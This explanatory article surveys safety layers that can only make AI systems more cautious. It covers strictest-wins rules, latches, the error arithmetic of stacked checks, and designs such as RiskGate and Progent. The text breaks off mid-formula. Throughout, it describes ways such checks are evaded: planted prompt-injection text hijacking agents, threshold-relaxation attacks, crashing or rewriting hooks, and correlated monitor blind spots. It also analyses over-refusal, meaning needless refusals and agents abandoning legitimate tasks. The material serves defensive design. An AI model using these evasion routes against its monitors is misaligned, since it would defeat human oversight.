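# Safety overrides that can only make an AI system more cautious

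## What a caution-only override is and why designers want one

A caution-only override is a layer in an AI system that can make the system's response stricter but never more permissive. It can block an action, hold it for a person to review or stop the system, but it cannot approve anything another part of the system has refused. Developers put such layers around chat assistants and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to pick actions and carry them out through software tools.

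In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) describe an agent that sends five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within half an hour. The bank's policy requires a second approver only for transfers of $5,000 or more, so a check applied to each transfer separately allows all five. Another check, applied to the whole sequence, detects repeated transfers to one recipient, each just under the limit and together worth $24,000. Banks call this pattern structuring, and the check blocks the fifth transfer. If the single-transfer check had refused the fifth transfer, approval from the sequence check would not have reversed the refusal, because a transfer goes ahead only if both checks allow it.

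Many systems can choose among more than two responses, which form a caution scale: allow, ask a person, fall back (hand the request to a weaker or more restricted model), refuse, halt. A caution-only override can either leave the current response unchanged or move it further along the scale. If every check works this way, the final response is the most cautious one that any check returned, which is the strictest-wins rule. Few designs use every step. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a proposal for routing agent actions, uses three (execute, ask, refuse), because guards with only two answers cannot distinguish actions that a person should be asked about from actions that should be refused.

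Such a layer can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is an intervention on something harmless. For example, a small firm might pay one supplier five invoices of $4,800 in an afternoon, and the layer might block the payments because they fit the structuring pattern. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful event on which the layer does not intervene. The first four transfers in the example were misses, because they had already gone out when the block came. Over-escalation is the broader term for any response more cautious than the case warrants, such as refusing a payment when asking the account holder about it would have been enough. An extra caution-only check may catch some misses, but it can never remove a false alarm that another check has raised.

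### Two meanings of "one-way"

The phrase "one-way" covers two easily confused properties. The first is that, within a single decision, no check can relax another check's verdict. The second is that a restriction, once triggered, stays in force until someone with the authority lifts it. A restriction that persists like this is called a latch, and the authorised step that lifts it is called a release.

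RiskGate, the system that Marín and Chaudhary describe, aims at both. Several stages run in order for each proposed action, and each can change "allow" to "block" but not the reverse. In their notation, the final decision is D₁ ∧ D₂ ∧ … ∧ Dₙ, which is true only if every term is true. A component called the Autopilot adjusts the thresholds at which alarms go off. It can leave a threshold unchanged, lower it so that the alarm goes off sooner, or stop the system. Only a human operator can raise a threshold again.

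A system can have the first property without the second. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a layer named AgentBound that checks each action against three authorities: the agent's delegated credentials, rules written by the agent's owner, and a description from the target site of what the action would do. Each check yields a verdict of permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the most restrictive one. In the paper's example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its credentials permit this but the owner's rules require review, so the action waits for human approval. AgentBound has no latch, because it fetches the owner's current rules at the start of each work cycle and a verdict from one cycle does not bind the next.

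The payment protocol *AESP* (2026) combines policies in the reverse way. An agent may hold several policies at once, and a payment goes through if any one of them permits it, even if others refuse. Adding a policy can therefore only widen what the agent may do. But a human must authorise any change that broadens the agent's permissions, in some cases with a biometric check. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a related rule in Progent, a permission system for agents. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, classifies each proposed policy update as narrowing or expanding the agent's permissions. Narrowing updates take effect automatically, while expanding ones require approval.

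Some designs that appear only to add caution can also remove it. *CARE* (2026) screens the commands that an agent tries to run on a computer and sorts them into allow, warn and deny. Denials are final, and warnings backed by strong evidence become denials. The remaining warnings go to a language model, which can clear them. The model defaults to denial when unsure, which reduces the risk, but an attacker who fools it gets a flagged command executed that would have stayed blocked without the model.

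*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes a middle course between permanent tightening and free adjustment. An agent's authority can rise and fall, but neither the agent nor any helper it delegates work to can exceed a ceiling that the user sets at the start. This guarantee depends on several conditions, including complete mediation, which means that every harmful action must pass through the check.

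### Refusal filters, escalation and shutdown

There are three kinds of caution-only override. A refusal filter refuses or falls back to a more restricted model when a classifier or rule classifies a request, an answer or a proposed action as forbidden. Escalation to people holds an action that crosses some limit of value, risk or uncertainty until a person has decided. A shutdown trigger halts the system or cuts off its tools when there are signs that the system as a whole has left its normal range.

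Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two models that sort chat messages against fixed lists of harms, are suited to the first job. *CAGE-1* (2026), an evaluation scheme for business agents, describes a typical escalation in which an agent is asked to pay a registered vendor $75,000, but company policy requires a finance approver for payments above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment but can't send it until the approver signs. RiskGate has a shutdown trigger that monitors the algorithm setting its alarm thresholds. If that algorithm's instability rises roughly three standard deviations above its baseline, the trigger restores conservative fixed thresholds and blocks every tool not classed as safe.

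Escalation to a human reviewer can follow the one-way rule even though the reviewer can approve the action, provided that approval lifts only the hold escalation imposed and leaves every other refusal in place. In AgentBound, as Kaul and colleagues specify it, approval satisfies only the review requirement. If the agent's credentials do not cover the action, it still cannot be executed.

### The case for one-way authority

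Advocates expect any layer to be fooled sometimes, and ask what an attacker gains when that happens. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models that grade other agents. A grader that is occasionally wrong is still usable, but if it has final authority over an optimiser that runs for thousands of rounds, the optimiser will find and exploit its errors. On this view, the grader's role matters more than its accuracy, and it should serve as an adviser.

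*Governed Individuation* (2026) bounds the probability that an agent that keeps learning after deployment will exceed its authorised ceiling. What the agent learns may influence which action it proposes, but the learned parts can never write to the gate that passes or refuses the proposal. The bound therefore depends on the error rate of the gate's verifier and the strength of the cryptography, however wrong the learned parts are. A badly mistaken agent becomes "timid or inefficient" and gains no authority. *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, similarly restricts a reviewer that has to read material an attacker may have planted. The reviewer's tools can read files and session records but cannot run commands, write files or reach the network, so an attacker who takes it over can degrade the evidence but not control the machine. Both designs rely more heavily on whichever component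 can permit actions, so a weak verifier weakens the bound.

Marín and Chaudhary extend the argument from single verdicts to thresholds that change over time. They require "monotonic restriction", meaning that no intervention may enlarge the set of states in which the system is allowed to operate. The requirement is meant to prevent an attack on systems that relax their own limits. RiskGate measures drift by KL divergence, a statistic for how far the agent's recent mix of actions departs from a reference mix, and computes a safety margin as (threshold − drift) / threshold. In their worked example, the threshold is 0.085 bits. If drift reaches 0.10, the margin is about −0.18 and the system counts as outside its limits. If an attacker can induce the system to raise the threshold to 0.20, the same drift gives a margin of +0.5, which counts as comfortably inside, even though the agent's behaviour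 has not improved. This attack fails if the software can only tighten the threshold.

These designers reject emergency override flags that loosen a running system, because someone with a stolen password could use one to disable the defences while they still appeared to be on. They also reject automatic recovery, in which a system relaxes a threshold after a violation so it can resume. In their design, a violation stops the system, is logged and triggers a message to a human.

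This rests on a claim about two kinds of error. Over-restriction, they write, is "costly but reversible". A person who finds that a blocked payment was legitimate can still send it. Under-restriction does little harm at the time but cannot be undone, because the fraudulent payment has settled or the data has left the system.

The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no measurements of performance, such as detection rates, false-alarm rates or delays. Its worked cases apply the equations with assumed parameters. Marín and Chaudhary call monotonic restriction "the weakest theoretical link" of their framework because they show that it removes one known attack, but not how far a capable attacker could still distort the system's estimates.

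The design also departs from its own principle in places. Alongside the Autopilot, RiskGate has a learning algorithm that chooses drift thresholds from experience, which the paper treats as a slow, acceptable path to less restriction. Thresholds can therefore loosen without a person, and a patient attacker might exploit this by shaping the algorithm's feedback. The scoring doesn't favour caution either. A false alarm loses 2 points and a miss loses 1. The paper presents this as a preference for caution, but it penalises the cautious error more. A correct block gains 1.5 points and a correct allow gains 0.5, so the difference between a right and wrong decision is 2.5 points whether the action is harmful or safe. An algorithm that maximises this score does best to block only when harm is more likely than not.

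Measurements do exist for a much simpler check, a fixed set of rules applied between a payment agent's transfer request and the transfer itself. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models, with and without this check. People had written the attacks during a public contest to trick a payment agent in a simulated bank. At the levels where the policy permitted some recipients and forbade others, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 evaluations without the check and none in 69,297 with it. The check denied 187 of the 25,640 transfer calls it examined, so it did not achieve this by blocking everything.

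That is good evidence that a one-way check can hold while the model behind it is being fooled. But the evidence is narrower than the zero suggests, because the same list of permitted recipients determines both what the check denies and what counts as a failure. The result shows that the software applied the list and that no transfer bypassed it, but it does not show whether the list was right. Two of the 790 contest sessions also accounted for half of the attacks that succeeded without the check, and the check implements Uchibeke's own specification.

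### The same asymmetry in written rules

The idea also appears in instructions that developers write for the models themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, calls for more caution toward instructions that unlock non-default behaviour than toward instructions to be more conservative. In one example, a business that builds on Claude has allowed it to curse, but a message in the user's part of the conversation, purporting to come from that business, tells Claude not to. Claude cannot verify the sender, but it can simply comply because it would honour the same request from an ordinary user. It would give an unverified instruction to unlock a behaviour only the trust due to a user.

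As with the payment check, a forger who can only make the system stricter has little to gain. Askell and colleagues reason similarly about pausing. They want Claude to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to stop, even if it disagrees, partly because this "null action" is rarely harmful. However, their constitution for Claude guides a model's judgment through training, whereas a gate in front of a payment tool works whatever the model concludes. The constitution also limits the preference for restriction, since users keep some entitlements that a business cannot take away.

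### Is more caution always the safer error?

All these arguments depend on the assumption that when a layer errs, too much caution is safer than too little. Askell and colleagues do not accept this as a general rule in the constitution. They write that, for Anthropic, unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and they treat the risk of Claude being overly cautious as just as real as the risk of it being harmful.

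Even a correct refusal can leave a user's legitimate request undone. In a banking test in *FORK* (2026), an agent tried to update a scheduled rent payment as its user had asked, but the update also contained a new recipient that an attacker had planted in a file. The guardrail rejected the whole update with a fixed message that did not identify the offending part. The attack failed, but the agent gave up and the rent stayed at its old amount of 1,100. This happened in all five attempts with that message.

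*AgentTrust* (2026) starts instead with a limit on caution. Its system must never impose a hard block on a harmless action, and may at most issue a warning or require human review. The paper reports no violations of this rule in a replay of 45,000 actions. No system can identify harmless actions with certainty, so in practice the rule reserves hard blocks for cases where the system is confident of danger. Limiting the damage caution can do would be unnecessary if caution were always the safer error. A blocked payment can usually go out the next day, but when delaying or stopping an action is itself the harm, later human review cannot undo the error.

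## Combining checks so that the strictest verdict wins

The caution scale runs from 0 (allow) to 4 (halt). If several checks return the verdicts v₁, v₂, …, vₖ, the strictest-wins rule sets the final response to max(v₁, v₂, …, vₖ). The order of the checks doesn't affect the result. If another check returns w, the response becomes the larger of w and the old maximum, so it can only stay the same or become stricter. An action goes ahead freely only if every check returns 0, so the set of freely permitted actions is the intersection of the sets that the individual checks freely permit. Adding a check can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

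Two widely used coding agents let the strictest verdict win. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a documentation page for the agent Codex, when several rules match a shell command, Codex chooses forbidden over prompt and prompt over allow. Codex also splits simple compound commands and checks each part, so a rule that allows a script to add files to a repository does not also allow it to delete the whole disk. If a script contains variables or redirections, Codex instead matches its rules against the entire script. A rule allowing `git add` then no longer applies, but neither does a rule forbidding `rm`, because Codex takes the strictest verdict only from the rules that match.

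Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code ranks the verdicts of hooks, which are small programs that users attach to inspect each tool call, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow. A deferred call waits until the program running Claude Code has collected an answer. A hook that returns nothing has no effect on the verdict. It is less clear how to rank a hook that breaks, and Claude Code's response depends on the failure. It lets the call proceed if the hook relies on an external tool that returns an error, but blocks the call if a hook supplied through Anthropic's developer kit runs out of time. Letting calls proceed after a failure means that anyone who can crash a check can remove it, while blocking them lets the same person stop the agent.

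### Limits, duties and verdicts

Checks can return more than verdicts. In AgentBound, each of the three authorities also returns constraints, such as a spending cap; obligations, such as human approval or the removal of personal data; and a record of the policy version it applied. Kaul and colleagues add three rules to the strictest-wins rule for verdicts: every constraint applies, every obligation must be met, and AgentBound keeps every policy record with the decision. Suppose an agent's credentials cap an advertising campaign at $5,000 and its owner's rules cap it at $3,000. Both authorities permit the campaign, so the strictest verdict is "permit", and only the rule about constraints holds the agent to $3,000. Kaul and colleagues have specified a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published results.

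*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot defence that blocks if any of its checks finds a problem. A separate language model assesses whether fulfilling the request would provide something harmful, whether the user is claiming authority to unlock an answer, whether the conversation is escalating towards a harmful goal, and whether the drafted reply is harmful. On four sets of attacks, the defence cut the share that extracted harmful content from 45 to 1 percent, 10 to 0 percent, 30 to 2 percent and 74 to 14 percent. It also refused 8 percent of 120 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

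Guida and colleagues then removed each gate in turn. No removal reduced the number of successful attacks or increased needless refusals, which must be true when the strictest verdict wins. Removing the gate that reads the drafted reply cut needless refusals from 8 to 2 percent, but raised attack success on the hardest set from 14 to 32 percent.

The firewall built by Guida and colleagues blocks when a single gate objects, because averaging can dilute one strong warning among several weak ones. Two comparison systems that reduce the conversation to a single score let through 40 and 50 percent of the hardest attacks. The comparison probably makes the firewall look better than it is, since Guida and colleagues rebuilt both of the other systems from published descriptions and developed their own gates' instructions using conversations from the test sets.

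### When a layer can rewrite the action

Adding a check cannot widen the set of permitted actions, but this guarantee covers only the checks' verdicts. *ProcRoute* (Sagayam, 2026) proves the guarantee for a system that controls which applications on a computer may reach a company's internal network. Administrators can attach filter programs at several levels of the operating system's process hierarchy, and a connection goes ahead only if every filter allows it.

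The proof assumes that the filters only allow or deny, but Linux also lets such programs change the destination address. One filter might allow a connection to a permitted server, and another program might then change the address to a server that the first filter never checked. If every verdict is "allow", the strictest-wins rule correctly allows the connection, even though the first filter's verdict was for the original address.

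Claude Code faces this problem because its hooks can rewrite a command as well as check it. In auto mode, a server reviews the command Claude wrote, so Claude Code can deny the call if a hook has since changed it. Claude may then submit the changed command for review. If Claude repeats that command exactly, the hook can still object, but Claude Code discards any further rewriting, so the command that runs is the one the server reviewed. Anthropic exempts some hooks in users' settings and plugins. These can change shell commands and file edits without triggering the denial, so the safety of those changes depends on whoever wrote the hook.

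Updating the rules of a running system can open a similar gap. ProcRoute keeps a list of each application's permissions and a list of internal addresses. A missing permission means "deny", but a missing internal address means "allow", because the system treats that address as part of the public internet. Sagayam's procedure deletes old permissions before adding new ones, but adds new internal addresses before deleting old ones, so a connection that both the old and new policies forbid stays forbidden throughout the update. In a test with 1.2 million connection attempts during updates, the system wrongly allowed none.

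### How errors add up

Let a be a check's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests it intervenes on, and b its miss rate, the share of harmful requests it lets through. Suppose k checks have the same rates and err independently. A harmless request passes only if all k checks let it through, which has probability (1 − a)^k, so the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − a)^k. A harmful request passes only if all k checks miss it, so the combined miss rate is b^k.

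With five checks, a = 1% and b = 20%, false alarms rise to 4.9% and misses fall to 0.032%. On these figures, stacking looks well worthwhile, since false alarms grow about fivefold while misses shrink by a factor of 625.

A designer who wants to keep the total false-alarm rate at 1 percent has to make each check less sensitive. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the correction for independent checks. For a combined rate of α across k checks, each check needs a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), which is about 0.2 percent for five checks and a total of 1 percent. Raising a check's alarm threshold also raises its miss rate, b, above 20 percent. The paper also reports tests of classifiers that raise an alarm when the text reaching a safety filter changes in character. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair 48, and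 all three together also 48. The combinations used unadjusted thresholds, so they were also allowed more false alarms in total.

### Checks that fail together

The combined miss rate is b^k only if the checks miss harmful requests independently. If all five checks miss the same fifth of harmful requests, the combined miss rate is still 20 percent. Their false alarms may not overlap, however. The combined false-alarm rate always lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of the rates, here between 1 and 5 percent. In the worst case, five checks produce five times as many false alarms as one check without catching any more harmful requests.

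For two checks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both checks miss 20 percent, this simplifies to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Together they miss 4 percent if they are independent, 12 percent if their correlation is 0.5, and 20 percent if they are perfectly correlated. The second check still helps if it catches anything the first one misses, but it may help far less than multiplying the two miss rates implies.

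*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which uses the same multiplication to estimate layered defences, warns that checks built from one model family fail together. A single model runs all four gates of the Cognitive Firewall, and Guida and colleagues acknowledge that one successful injection, meaning text that hijacks the model's instructions, could flip all four verdicts, though they did not test this. On ordinary attacks, the gates were close to independent. When harmful tasks were split into innocent-looking questions, the gates that act before the chatbot replies contained 54 percent of conversations, and the gate that reads the reply contained 60 percent. Together they contained 78 percent, compared with the 82 percent expected if they were independent, a difference of about two conversations in 50.

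Separate products can share a blind spot too. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wording. The target model refused 344 of them when the wording was blunt but answered them when it was softer. Karne then tested seven monitors on these requests, each set to flag 1 percent of harmless chat messages. Four of the monitors classify text, and three read the target model's internal activity.

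The best single monitor let 153 of the 344 requests through. The best pair let only 108 through, but its false-alarm rate was 1.8 percent. At that same rate, the best single monitor let 116 through, so adding the second monitor stopped only eight more requests. When total false alarms were held at 1 percent and a request was flagged if any monitor flagged it, no pair beat the best single monitor, and all seven together did worse, letting 184 through. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne attributes this to wording. The monitors and the model they protect all treat blunt language as a sign of harm, so a softly worded request gets past both the monitors and the model.

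Combined checks can also raise false alarms that none of them raises alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around one model and tested them on harmless prompts. When each safeguard ran alone, the worst refused 39 percent of the prompts, and 60 percent were refused by at least one. The full stack refused 83 percent. If all seven had only filtered prompts, the stack would have refused exactly that 60 percent. But one adds instructions that encourage refusal and another scrambles characters in the prompt, so later safeguards may see a different input. This resembles the ProcRoute exception, except that the rewriting here probably added caution instead of removing it. The separate refusals clearly overlapped, so the safeguards were not independent, even though independence would have predicted a combined rate of 81 percent, close to the measured 83.

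The size of these rates is also a reason to be cautious about the figure a = 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the adjustable safeguards to block 1 percent of ordinary instructions. But a false-alarm rate depends on both the check and the requests it receives, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can push it far higher.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a check flags 95 percent of harmful requests but also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million requests, the check flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged requests, or 0.94 percent, are harmful, even though the check classifies about 99 percent of all requests correctly.

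Test sets often contain so many harmful cases that they hide how many alerts would be false if harm were rare. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, 8.1 percent of the test cases are harmful, a rate the paper calls realistic. A language-model judge detects 95.4 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent, so 60 percent of its alerts are correct. A pattern-matching monitor detects 86 percent, but its false-alarm rate is 78 percent, so only 8.9 percent of its alerts are correct. If only one case in 10,000 were harmful, the language-model judge, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, would raise nearly 600 false alarms for each correct alert.

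The rarity of harmful requests also affects how much each added check is worth. The table covers a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and assumes as before that the checks are independent and that each has a 1 percent false alarm rate and a 20 percent miss rate. The last column shows how many false alarms the newest check adds for each harmful request that only it catches.

| Checks | False alarms | Harmful requests missed | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
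|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 | 125 |
| 2 | 19,900 | 4 | 620 |
| 3 | 29,700 | 0.8 | 3,060 |
| 4 | 39,400 | 0.16 | 15,200 |
| 5 | 49,000 | 0.032 | 75,000 |

Each check adds nearly 10,000 false alarms but leaves only a fifth of the remaining harmful requests for the next check to find. These figures rest on the most favourable assumptions, and those in the last column would be worse if the checks tended to miss the same requests.

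### What a needless intervention costs

Whether 620 false alarms are a fair price for one catch depends on what the two errors cost. Let Cf be the cost of a needless intervention, Cm the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a request is harmful given everything the system knows about it. Letting the request through has an expected cost of p × Cm. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cf. Intervention is cheaper when (1 − p) × Cf < p × Cm, which rearranges to

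p > Cf / (Cf + Cm).

Suppose a needless refusal costs $5 in lost time and a missed harm costs $5,000. The threshold for refusing is then 5/5,005, or about 0.1 percent. The flagged request in the base-rate example has a 0.94 percent chance of being harmful, so the system should refuse it even though the flag is almost certainly false. If a missed harm costs only $200, the threshold rises to 2.4 percent and the system should let the same request through. A check is therefore not necessarily too strict just because most of its alarms are false.

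If a designer sets Cf to zero, the threshold falls to zero, and the best policy is to refuse any request that has any chance of being harmful, which in practice is nearly every request. An evaluation that counts only blocked attacks has the same effect, though few designers would set Cf to zero explicitly. If a needless refusal costs $5 and a harm costs $5,000, the second check in the table is worth adding because it costs about $3,100 in needless refusals for each harm it prevents. The third costs about $15,300 per harm prevented and the fifth costs $375,000, so neither is worth adding. If needless refusals cost nothing, all five checks are worth adding, as is any further check that prevents some harm.

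The calculation changes again when the system can ask a person. If asking costs $1 and the person always decides correctly and in time, asking is better than allowing or refusing when p is between 0.02 and 80 percent, so the system should refuse only when harm is very likely. Real reviewers make mistakes and have limited time, which narrows the range where asking is best.

### When one doubt escalates the whole case

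Strict combination also raises the number of cases that need a second look. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) studies a small language model that answers five questions about each case, such as an invoice or a security alert, and attaches a confidence to each answer. The model keeps an answer if its confidence meets a threshold and escalates it otherwise. Nandakishore chose the thresholds on 200 synthetic cases and tested them on another 200.

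When the system judged each answer separately, with a threshold of 0.70, it kept 64.4 percent of answers on the cases used to choose the threshold and 67.2 percent on the test cases. When a single uncertain answer escalated the whole case, with a threshold of 0.80, it kept only 5.0 percent of the cases used to choose the threshold and 5.5 percent of the test cases (11 of 200).

Part of that gap comes from the different thresholds. With both thresholds at 0.80, the system keeps 53.4 percent of single answers in the test group, but only 5.5 percent of cases when all five answers must pass. Most of the remaining gap comes from requiring five passes instead of one. If each answer had an independent 53.4 percent chance of passing, all five would pass 4.3 percent of the time. On the same assumption, about 87 percent of individual answers would have to pass for the system to keep half of all cases.

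The extra caution did not visibly improve accuracy. Answers in the 11 accepted cases were right 85.5 percent of the time, against 86.0 percent for answers accepted individually, and both fell short of the 90 percent target. Eleven cases are too few for a precise comparison, and answers were counted as right if they agreed with labels from another language model. But the result fits a known defect of the confidence scores. Some wrong answers received the maximum score of 1.0, so requiring five high scores does little to remove confident mistakes.

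### Voting and cascades

A strictest-wins system also discards evidence that its checks could have pooled. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and two independent checks each find signs that multiply the odds of harm by 20. Each finding alone raises the probability of harm to about 2 percent. If each check intervenes only above 10 percent, both return "allow" and the system allows the request, even though the two findings together raise the probability to about 29 percent. But pooling scores does not reliably help in practice. When Karne averaged two monitors' scores instead of flagging whenever either monitor did, only one of 21 pairs beat the best single monitor.

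Industrial shutdown systems often use voting. Three sensors measure the same quantity, such as the pressure in a vessel, and the plant shuts down when at least two report a dangerous value. This two-out-of-three rule is not one-way, because two normal readings override a dangerous one. If the sensors err independently, each with false-alarm rate a and miss rate b, the combined rates are 3a² − 2a³ and 3b² − 2b³.

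With a = 1% and b = 20%, voting gives 0.03 percent false alarms and 10.4 percent misses, both lower than with a single sensor. Intervening on any one of the three alarms would give 3 percent false alarms and 0.8 percent misses. When one request in 10,000 is harmful, about 23 percent of interventions after a vote are correct, compared with 0.3 percent when any single alarm is enough. But voting misses 13 times as many harmful requests as intervening on any single alarm.

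Voting suits sensors that measure the same thing, but AI safety checks often look for different dangers, so a majority can outvote the only check that can detect the problem. In the Cognitive Firewall tests, 16 probes relied on false claims of authority. The gate that examines such claims blocked 12 of them before the chatbot replied. Without that gate, the firewall blocked none of them at that stage. A rule requiring two of the early gates to agree would have let all 12 through.

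In a cascade, a screening stage flags requests and a reviewing stage can clear the flags. The system intervenes only if both stages object, so false alarms fall and misses rise, the reverse of what happens when the strictest verdict wins. If the stages err independently, their false-alarm rates multiply, while a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. Two stages with the earlier rates of 1 percent false alarms and 20 percent misses would together have 0.01 percent false alarms and 36 percent misses. Designers therefore make the screening stage very sensitive and accept many false flags from it. Suppose it misses 1 percent of harmful requests and flags 10 percent of harmless ones, and the reviewer misses 5 percent of the harmful requests it sees and confirms 1 percent of the false flags. The cascade then has 0.1 percent false alarms and about 6 percent misses.

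*PHISHREV+* (2026) shows that a careful reviewer may clear few flags. It adds logical rules that can reverse the verdicts of four phishing classifiers. With all four rules active, one classifier's false alarms fell from 41 to 39 while its misses stayed at 43. The other three classifiers each had one fewer false alarm, also without new misses. In total, the rules changed five of 9,144 predictions, all correctly. Versions with fewer rules cleared more flags, but they added between 2 and 24 misses for one of the classifiers.

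A cascade can still be part of a strictest-wins system if its reviewing stage clears only the flags that its own screening stage raised, the same condition that applies to a human reviewer. Anthropic's production classifiers, for example, use a screen that takes little compute, followed by a stronger check. The whole cascade counts as one check with one verdict, so designers have to include the reviewing stage's mistakes in the cascade's miss rate.

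## Restrictions that stay in force until someone lifts them

The strictest-wins rule settles one decision at a time. If a check blocks an agent's payment at step 40 and returns "allow" for another payment at step 41, the agent carries on as if nothing had happened. A latch carries the strictest verdict forward instead. If vₜ is the verdict at step t, the response in force at that step is

Rₜ = max(Rₜ₋₁, vₜ),

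which only a release can lower.

Latches are useful because checks sometimes miss harmful actions. Suppose an attacker makes a hijacked agent attempt ten harmful actions, and a check has an independent 20 percent chance of missing each one. Without a latch, two of the ten succeed on average. If the first detection stops the agent for good, an attempt succeeds only when the check has missed it and every earlier one, so the average falls to 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + …, or about 0.25.

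### What a latch costs a harmless system

A latch makes false alarms persist too. If a check raises a false alarm with probability a at each step, independently of other steps, the probability that it has locked a harmless system after n steps is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

Suppose a check has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm at each step, independent of the other steps, and no one lifts the resulting restriction. The probability that a false alarm has locked the system passes 50 percent at step 693 and reaches 63 percent by step 1,000. With five independent checks, each with the same false-alarm rate, the probability after 1,000 steps is 99.3 percent.

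A single check of this kind blocks an average of one harmless step in 1,000 without a latch and 368 with a permanent latch, because the first alarm also blocks every step after it. Keeping the probability of lock-up to at most 5 percent over 1,000 steps requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.005 percent per step, and a check that insensitive will usually miss more attacks. This calculation overstates the risk of lock-up if false alarms come in bunches, since the same number of alarms then falls on fewer systems. This can happen when one odd but harmless task sets off the same check repeatedly.

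In RiskGate, tightening without release can end with the Autopilot stopping the system. This happens if the agent is at the edge of its permitted range and an alarm threshold would have to go below its floor. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the Autopilot always has a permitted move, but the proof relies on stopping always being permitted. They do not prove that the agent can keep working. That would require tightening to correct the agent's behaviour faster than it drifts, which they leave for later tests.

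### Permissions that shrink freely and grow only with approval

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) makes lifting restrictions on an agent's tool calls part of the system's ordinary operation. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to particular tools with particular arguments, such as messages to one recipient. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

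In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first policy from this request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The policy allows only a search for Alice's email.

After each tool call, the language model decides whether the policy might need to change. It does so without seeing the result of the call, so text planted in that result cannot influence the decision. If a change might be needed, the model then reads the result and proposes a new policy, P′. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy allows. A solver tests whether

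A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the current policy already allows every call the new one would allow. If this holds, the update is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval as an expansion, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one.

Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent to the user on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes adding the tools for reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages. The solver classifies this as an expansion, so the agent needs approval to continue. Once the agent has found the Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This is a narrowing, so it applies immediately.

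One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver classifies the proposal as another expansion, and the approver can refuse it. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

Researchers tested Progent on two benchmarks that use planted text to try to hijack an agent. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work, attack success fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In both tests, the researchers had Progent approve every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. The figures therefore show how well policies written by a language model work when nobody enforces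 the one-way rule.

On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, with updates switched off, cut attack success to 2.5 percent. Allowing updates and approving every expansion cut it to 1.0 percent, probably because many updates narrow the policy as the agent learns details such as the right recipient. Agents also completed more tasks under this setting. Denying every expansion reduced attack success slightly further, and human approval brought it to zero.

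On this benchmark, most of the protection came from the first policy, and restricting expansions could add at most one percentage point. Restricting them might matter more against an attacker who targets the updating model, but three such attacks raised attack success only marginally, even with automatic approval. The zero also depends on Shi and colleagues' favourable assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness, would not allow money transfers to just anyone, and would reject a malicious address. The same reviewer also checked the first policy, so the result does not isolate the value of reviewing expansions.

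Only 6 percent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer need not spend much time approving them. Denying every expansion would save that time, but in the example it would have stopped Alice's task along with the attack.

### Why an attacker can wait for a fading score

Progent writes a new policy for each request. Some agents now work through a long series of tasks unattended, and *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that these agents are vulnerable if their guards keep no information from one task to the next. If a guard stops 95 percent of attacks and faces one independent attack per task, the chance that at least one attack succeeds exceeds 50 percent after fourteen tasks.

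Wu and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to treat the risk in each task as independent, since a fixed rule blocks the same attack every time. In their measurements, attack success against a guard that resets rose from 2.9 percent over five tasks to 6.2 percent over ten, but was still 6.2 percent over twenty. Constant, independent risk would have produced about 11 percent over twenty tasks. Their stronger argument for memory concerns attacks spread over several tasks, where no single task contains enough evidence to raise an alarm.

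Their system, LoopHarness, keeps a risk score from one task to the next:

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γᵢΞᵢ₋₁).

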